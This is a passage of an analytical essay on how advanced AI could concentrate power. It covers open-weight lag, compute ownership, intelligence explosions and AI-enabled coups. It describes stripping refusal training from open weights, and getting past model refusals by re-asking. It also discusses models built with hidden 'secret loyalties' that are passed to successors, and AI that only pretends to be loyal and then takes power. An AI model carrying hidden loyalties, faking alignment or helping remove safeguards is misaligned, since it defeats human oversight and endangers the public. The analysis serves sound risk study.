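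It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which they regard as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras is a small sample, and the leading companies have usually released something better by the time an open model matches the first model of an era. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and the forum analysis found that the lag had been growing since January 2025.

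Open models may not match every advance within the same few months. AISI made this point in July, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Open models did keep up that time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December an open model performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

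### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these measurements start when a closed model is released to the public, but its developer has it before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider the case in which Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable. If an open model matches a closed one four months after the closed one's release, the lag measured from the end of training is nearly eight months with a 114-day delay and about eleven months with a delay as long as GPT-4's.

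Developers may hold a model back to test its safety or for commercial reasons, and governments can add to the delay. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while anyone could already download GLM-5.2. Some models are never released, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the gap. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so they probably do not explain why open models seem to be catching up faster.

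The hidden part of the lead gives the public extra time to prepare only if the developer tells someone what its model can do. A developer that wanted to seize power would have strong reasons to keep that secret. It would be using its best internal model while everyone else judged how far behind they were by looking at the released one.

### Holding the weights and having the chips

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on one or two ordinary external hard drives. But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in its AI chips' memory. Nvidia's B300, one of the chips CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 288 gigabytes of memory. K3 would therefore need at least ten B300s, or in practice two servers with eight each. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter could reduce this to one server, perhaps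 with some loss of quality.

Renting sixteen chips at an assumed $4 per chip-hour costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could afford that, and so could a rich criminal group. Individuals can run smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier, and sometimes more recent ones.

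Running millions of copies of a model takes a lot of chips. If sixteen chips could run 100 copies at once, a million copies would take 160,000 chips. Most of the world's chips are in very few places. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of global AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even a model's own developer can run short. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity.

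Actors without chips can rent open models from hosting companies. One of these, Fireworks, already processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But a host can watch its customers and turn them away, so a group that rents has much less privacy than one with its own servers. Governments would also find it much easier to notice a data centre with 160,000 chips than two servers in a basement.

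### Why safeguards on open weights do not last

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the monitoring and filters that a company uses when it runs its own model. They can also weaken or remove the model's tendency to refuse, which developers create by training it on examples of requests it should decline. This tendency is stored in the weights, so they can change it by training the model a little more on examples of compliance, or by finding the internal activity that goes with refusing and suppressing it. Either method takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute.

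Often a user doesn't need to do this. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks.

It should be harder to restore a skill that the model never learned. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds the company unusually frank about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. Yet K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Its general skill at programming and planning may make up for much of what Moonshot left out, and somebody with suitable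 data and chips could train it further.

### Openness as a check on power

Suppose only two or three companies had very capable AI, and one of them, or the government with authority over it, tried to take over. Everyone else would have to resist without comparable tools, or with rented ones that the would-be ruler might be able to switch off. Open weights would give them a model that nobody could take away. AISI lists more ordinary benefits of open weights alongside the risks. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it not to change, and researchers can study its internal workings.

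Open models can also help with defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

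Some of the best-known participants in this debate have money at stake. Delangue's company depends on open models. Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed ones. He writes that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but he also suggests testing every powerful model, open or closed. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has called a world dominated by open weights "a dystopian hellscape".

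A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw one it has published. When nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, this is a good reason to wait, whatever anyone's motives. Waiting is harder when several developers decide separately, because the one most confident that its model is safe will tend to publish first. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 41%.

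Supporters of openness can reply that waiting may be irreversible too. If a company used its monopoly on a very capable model to take power, nobody would get another chance to publish the weights. And a developer that expects a rival to publish an equally good model in three months would expect holding back to delay the spread of capabilities by only three months.

Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different thresholds. Publishing a model means more actors might reach the fixed threshold for destruction, but it may keep any one actor from reaching the relative threshold for conquest. But it does little to prevent conquest if the people who download the model have a few hundred chips and the would-be ruler has millions. Several governments with large data centres could balance one another by sharing a leading model privately. That would give far fewer actors the means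 to destroy civilization than publishing it would, provided the governments could keep the weights secure.

### What a lag of a few months makes possible

A lag of a few months between closed and open models would only delay an actor that wants to destroy civilization. If a closed model became good enough to help design a pathogen that could do this, an open model might well offer the same help within a year. The actor would still need a laboratory, the skill to use it and a way to avoid being caught, so the number of capable actors would rise much less than the number of downloads. It could still rise a great deal if the model's help had been the hardest of these things to get. Defenders could use the lag to prepare, but the open model would then remain available throughout a deliberation period lasting centuries.

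The same lag makes conquest much harder for anyone relying on open weights. Taking power over everyone requires an advantage, and a published model doesn't provide one by itself because the leader can download it too. But a state that already had a large share of the world's chips could catch up with the leader by stealing its best unreleased model, and might overtake it. Open models could make such thefts easier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users. A small faction inside a powerful government might also use an open model to do work that a company's own model would refuse.

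Settling space would still take an enormous amount of energy, which weights don't provide. Creating a population of artificial minds would take chips in proportion to its size, so someone with the weights and a few servers might be able to run hundreds of copies but not billions. However, anyone who held the weights could try to choose those minds' convictions, and the original developer could not veto the choice or switch the copies off.

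## Why the largest developers can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Cheaper training helps everyone who trains AI models, including the company that already has the best one. A small developer can match last year's best models for less money, but by then the largest developer has usually moved on. Being behind hardly matters to an actor bent on destruction, but conquest requires being stronger than all rivals, and lower prices alone won't give anyone that advantage.

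### The performance effect

Alongside the access effect, Pilz and colleagues describe the performance effect, in which rising compute efficiency lets every budget buy more performance.

Suppose one company can spend $10 billion on training, another can spend $1 billion, and a hundred smaller ones can spend $10 million each. Training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million, so only the two largest companies can afford it. If training then becomes ten times as efficient, the cost falls to $10 million and all 102 companies can afford it. But every company's budget now goes ten times as far, so the largest still has five times as much effective compute (operations adjusted for the quality of the training methods) as all the others together. The efficiency gain has raised the number of actors above the fixed threshold from two to 102 but left only one above the relative threshold.

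The largest developers therefore usually find new capabilities first. By the time a middling company can train a model with dangerous capability X, the leader may already have an even more dangerous capability Y, and may be the only one to have it for a while.

Followers can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once efficiency has risen tenfold. That takes about 18 months if efficiency rises 4.5-fold a year, and about nine months if it rises 24-fold a year. The faster rate halves the lag, but the leader still has ten times as much compute. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months partly because the whole field is moving fast.

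The leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. Some of these companies also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than outsiders pay.

### Ceilings, entrenchment and zero-sum contests

A lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little. A ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device only has to recognize twenty commands, making it better at rare words doesn't make it more useful. Once the leader is near a ceiling, each gain in efficiency mostly helps the followers.

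Helping someone build a weapon may have a practical ceiling of this kind, since a better model adds little if an existing one can already guide its user through every step. The leading developer might still use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of its model for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work everywhere, because even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

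Leading developers can also keep their position after losing their performance advantage, which Pilz and colleagues call a winner-takes-all effect. A company that builds its chatbot into widely used office software makes it hard for customers to switch to an equally good rival. It can also use its early profits to cut its costs or shut competitors out. Political power can work the same way, since a group that used a two-year lead to take over a government could keep control once others had equally capable models.

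In a zero-sum contest, where one side gains only what another loses, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of lawsuits and financial trading, where being marginally faster can win the whole profit. Conquest is also zero-sum, but a tiny advantage would rarely be enough. Defenders have fortifications, allies and sometimes nuclear weapons, so a country with slightly better AI than its neighbour could not simply invade. The relative threshold for ruling everyone is probably a very large lead, so perhaps nobody meets it.

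In a shorter essay, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz concede that it is far from clear how competition between developers will turn out. Much depends on how large the leaders' initial advantage in money and chips is.

### Who has the chips and the money

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022.

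| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These are probably the five developers with the most compute, although Amazon and Microsoft may also have a lot for their own models. Several Chinese companies train models that are only months behind. Perhaps ten to fifteen firms can train something close to the frontier, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that these two countries account for almost all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

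Even so, the five leaders together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world total. The compute the five didn't use went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

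Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. From the same data, Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad, though Epoch AI later put China's share at about 10%. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

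OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents a data centre from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A company that wanted to use rented chips to seize power would need their owner not to notice or not to object, so fewer companies could seize power alone than could train a frontier model. No single company has more than half of all AI compute. The United States government might control more than half if it could make American companies obey it, because five of them own over 70% of the total.

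According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. But the final run is only a small part of a leading developer's spending. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work besides final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and another $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

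Spending has since grown quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, and the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic told investors it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. Some of the extra money only pays for higher prices, since chips are scarce and rents have gone up.

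A follower with a fixed budget can improve every year and still fall further behind. If efficiency rises threefold a year and the leader also triples its spending each year, the follower's effective compute triples annually while the leader's grows ninefold. After three years, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's is 27 times what it was.

Spending can't keep growing like this for long. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. From then on, they could grow little faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been rising only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Investment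 in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks that quadrupling compute every year after that point would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Whatever the limit is, the leaders' rapid growth would end just when they had most of the world's AI compute. If the threshold for lock-in is relative, their share of compute matters more than their growth rate, so their lead could be most dangerous after the spending boom ends.

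### The argument that cheap models will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose budget grows exponentially will end up with little advantage. Their "meek" models are ones that people train or run on a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

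L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, and C is its training compute. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each doubling of C reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about fourfold a year for the first developer and fourteenfold for the second. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the leader has almost no loss left to remove while the other developer is still improving.

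After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million on a run. That is close to the actual growth since 2017, when the best language models cost roughly $1,000 to train by Gundlach and colleagues' account. After twenty years it would be spending more than $100 trillion, about the world's annual output. That can't happen, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because they find that the gap in loss changes little if investment stops growing after five years. The timing is less certain, since the gap takes about ten years to peak instead of three under an older estimate of how loss depends on compute.

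People who only want to run a model should catch up sooner than those who train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. A model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so even a small saving on running costs lets users run models that took disproportionately more compute to train.

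The paper's evidence is thin. The best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the best models overall seemed constant or growing.

A bigger difficulty is that a small difference in loss may be a large difference in what a model can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same MIT group, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures success. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, a developer with slower exponential growth always catches up eventually. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. Otherwise the leader keeps a permanent advantage,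 which may grow.

How much a leader's advantage matters can depend on the length of the task. Suppose a follower's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.1%. On a task with ten independent steps, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. If both error rates fall a hundredfold, the success rates become 99.9% and 99.99%, which are almost the same. But the longest task that each model can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to about 6,900 for the follower, and from 693 to about 69,000 for the leader. The choice of model would then matter little to a user with short tasks but a great deal to someone planning a year-long project.

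The same is true of chess. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the best engine has no useful advantage over an ordinary one against human players. When two engines play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. Destroying civilization is more like beating a human champion, while conquering it is more like a match between engines. Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for dangerous capabilities. A model either can or can't guide a novice through a laboratory procedure well enough, but there is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly the attacker adapts to a defender.

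However, these scaling laws suggest that more training compute brings only modest gains in quality. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about ninety times as much training compute. By the same rule, a tenfold advantage would cut errors by about 30% and make the longest manageable task about 1.4 times as long. With ten times the chips, a developer can also run ten times as many copies of the same model. In a direct contest between developers, the leader's larger number of copies might matter more than their quality. The rule may understate gains in quality, though, because it describes learning to predict a fixed body of text. Developers now also train models on problems that let the models go beyond human examples, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds there.

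The argument also assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms, but leading developers keep many of theirs secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that secrecy only delays the convergence, provided that public progress doesn't stop. This reply works well for a fixed threshold, since a deliberation period of several centuries would give everyone time to reach it. It is much less reassuring about conquest, because a ruler who took power in 2035 would not lose it just because cheap models caught up in 2050.

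So if Gundlach and colleagues are right, their conclusion is bad news about the risk of destruction and only slightly reassuring about the risk of conquest. They acknowledge both risks, writing that while the gap is large, trusted organizations can study powerful models before everyone has them, but small groups can also use that time to accumulate power.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

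Large developers can be the first to find something dangerous. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had asked the companies to pause this research. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

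In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings are without the details.

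This is roughly what Pilz and colleagues' model predicts, and the companies had a chance to warn somebody before anyone exploited the weaknesses. But a developer that tests its AI model carelessly may release it without noticing what it can do, and a malicious customer could then be the first to find out.

Restricting the findings gives organizations time to replace weak cryptography, but large ones can take many years to do so. If other developers' models are only months behind, someone else may find the same weaknesses before the replacements are finished. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

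Secrecy also has a drawback even if it works. Anyone who knows about a serious weakness can read or forge other people's messages until it is fixed. Keeping it secret prevents thousands of criminals from doing this, but gives a few companies and one government agency an advantage that their rivals may not know about. A faction planning to take power would find that advantage extremely useful, even though an honest company would not abuse it.

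### When AI does the AI research

So far, the leader has benefited from better methods at about the same rate as everyone else, apart from a few secrets. Pilz and colleagues mention that this could change if AI models become good enough to do AI research, because the company with the best models and the most chips could then use them to improve its own methods faster than anyone else can. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop of this kind, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

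Suppose the leader is four months ahead and its methods normally improve threefold a year. Its lead is then a factor of about 1.4 in effective compute. Now suppose the leader automates its research and progresses ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point, still four months later, the leader has made forty months of progress at the old rate, and its lead has grown from a factor of 1.4 to nearly 40.

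Later progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI, progress keeps accelerating and the gap between the leader and the follower widens further. If each doubling less than doubles it, progress slows after the initial jump unless somebody adds more chips. If the leader's methods approach the best that are physically possible, the leader has little room left to improve and the follower catches up.

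The tenfold speed-up is only an assumption. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company with a million AI researchers would not have a million times as many chips for experiments. This shortage could slow research considerably, since most of OpenAI's research compute already went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. It would slow a company with few chips even more.

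Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes intelligence explosions by what the AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only the algorithms and data. A company could do this with the chips it already had, and install each improvement on all of them within days. Davidson and colleagues expect this to concentrate power in one company or country. As few as one or two actors might share that power, plus any government that controlled them. The company might also be able to keep the explosion secret, because it would not need to build new factories.

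An AI-technology intelligence explosion also involves designing better chips. This would be slower because someone has to manufacture each new design, and it would need more companies to cooperate. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. Any of these countries could refuse to supply a developer it feared, or demand access to the resulting AI.

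In a full-stack intelligence explosion, AI and robots also build chip factories, power stations and more robots. Davidson and colleagues expect this kind to involve many countries and industries. It would probably favour China more than the other two kinds would, because China has a much larger share of the world's factories than of its AI chips. With several strong participants, quite possibly none could overpower the rest, although more of them might be able to cause a catastrophe.

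These types could also follow one another. A company that went through a software explosion first might have such good AI that suppliers and governments would accept its terms for the later stages, and it could then dominate a worldwide expansion. But even a leader 40 times ahead in effective compute would need time to turn better AI into weapons, money or political control, and rivals with nuclear weapons could threaten it in the meantime. A leader that wants to rule therefore has a strong reason to hide how fast its research is going.

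## How automation reduces the number of people needed to seize power

A leader who wants to use an organization's AI to seize power still needs many of its people to cooperate. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems did their jobs, a much smaller group could seize power, perhaps even one person.

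In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose each person a plot needs has an independent 95% chance of cooperating and keeping quiet. The chance that all of them do is 77% for a plot that needs five people, 8% for fifty, and practically zero for five hundred. Real soldiers do not decide independently, because most of them want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make a coup look certain to succeed, which would be unnecessary with machines that simply obeyed.

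### The argument for AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group take over a country, even an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

They start by predicting that AI will surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They calculate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. They also expect armies and governments to adopt these systems quickly, because their rivals will be doing the same and because a war or other crisis could cut testing short.

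They then describe three risk factors, any of which could put all this labour at the service of a few people. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader. For example, a president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and developers in a hurry might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for somebody else. The chief executive of an AI company could tell obedient AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually design or run weapons for the army.

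Exclusive access means a few people have much better AI than everyone else. This could be dangerous even if the army had no robots, since the group could secretly design and build its own. If the army did have robots, the group might hack them.

The last premise is that control of such systems would be enough to take over a state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. A coup could therefore become much easier before an army was fully automated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that a leader might not need force. With a large and loyal AI workforce, a government could watch its opponents closely, prosecute them for offences it ignores in its supporters, and replace officials who object.

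Taking over one country would not normally end a deliberation period, because the new ruler would still face other states, several of them with nuclear weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that very fast AI progress could make the leading country dominant, so whoever seized power there might go on to control the rest of the world. This is the least certain part of the argument, because it requires an enormous national lead as well as a successful coup. Even without conquering other countries, the ruler could withdraw from an agreement not to settle space, which might be enough to end the deliberation.

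The argument doesn't assume that anyone knows how to make AI reliably do what people want. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, a coup might succeed and the AI might then take power for itself. A careful plotter would worry about this, though an impatient one might not.

### Counting organizations and counting insiders

Each capable organization contains some number of insiders who could use its resources for their own ends. That number can rise while the number of organizations stays the same, so counting only organizations misses much of this danger.

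Suppose five organizations each have enough AI and weapons to take some irreversible step. At first, an insider who wanted to misuse them would need 500 willing colleagues, so no insider could realistically do it. Then AI takes over most of the work, and an insider needs only unrestricted access to the best model. In each organization, the chief executive, the head of security and four engineers have that access. As a result, 30 people could now act alone, even though the number of organizations has not changed.

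| Stage | Organizations | People needed | Insiders able to act alone | Median time until one acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff do the work | 5 | 500 | 0 | – |
| Six people in each have full access | 5 | 1 | 30 | 23 years |
| Only the chief executive has full access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 139 years |

The last column uses Sotos's formula and assumes that each insider has a one in a thousand chance of acting in any year. The bottom row shows that further automation could reduce the number of insiders again, if a chief executive replaced the engineers with AI and kept the access for himself. Having fewer insiders looks safer only if chief executives are no more tempted than engineers. If each chief executive had a one in a hundred chance of acting per year, the median would fall to 14 years, and there would be no engineers to notice what was happening.

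Which insiders matter depends on how they would end the deliberation. At most one organization can be strong enough to conquer everyone else, so the only people who could do so are its insiders and anyone who could steal control of it. If the danger is a pathogen that several companies' models could help create, insiders at all those companies matter.

### How much work one person can direct

So far automation has gone furthest in software. In 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding assistant in a different programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that AI agents produced most of the more than 800,000 new lines in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, said it took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have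 needed a year or two. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents.

GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer" and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub had no reason to distrust Toub, but someone with bad intentions could hide a lot in code that colleagues never read.

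Rewriting an existing program suits AI agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Willison (2026) describes a similar conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in which the AI cost an estimated $165,000. Bun's engineers could check the result against about a million automatic tests, but people planning a coup could not test their plan that way before trying it.

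METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every four months in METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly, though their abilities were getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that errors in measuring how long people take could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured at ten hours could be anything from about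 4 to 23 hours.

Succeeding half the time is good enough when a person can check the result and ask for another attempt. But a plot that depended on ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success and no retries, would have about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that when METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, they found none of them useful. Judging whether a general will stay loyal seems closer to that kind of task than to rewriting a program.

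AI companies are also automating the work of their own researchers, who are among the people most likely to notice a secret loyalty. METR examined this automation at Anthropic in October 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. He changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress.

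### Robots and the use of force

Physical work is much further from being automated, though robots are improving quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and then faced ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could play a tune on a toy piano. But together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none loaded all the laundry into a washing machine.

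Results on real machines are similarly mixed. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers tests that the robotics company XDOF ran with two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time across 16 tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first in these tests to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks progress on five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that if that pace continued for another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, for about $12 each. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and Playground notes that robots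 are still slow.

None of these robots could replace an infantry soldier. Nobody was trying to stop them in the tests, whereas a soldier has to cope with mud, broken equipment and enemy fire. But an army also needs mechanics, drivers and cooks, whose work is closer to loading a dishwasher than to playing a toy piano. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. At $18 an hour, a force of 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend more than that on computing, so money might not be the main obstacle once robots are good enough.

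Some uses of force don't require a humanoid robot's skills. An armed drone, for example, can threaten a crowd. Software can also search millions of messages for signs of dissent, so a ruler could automate surveillance and much office work well before replacing soldiers. In 2026, AI could probably replace many of the programmers and analysts that a plot needed, but not the troops. To stay in power, a regime would also need people to grow food, repair power lines and treat the sick, and those people could go on strike.

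### AI systems that refuse orders

One reply is that developers can train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such systems might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, since nobody could threaten their families or promise them promotion. A company that supplied these systems to an army could also write this rule into its contract, so that the head of state could not easily change their behavior.

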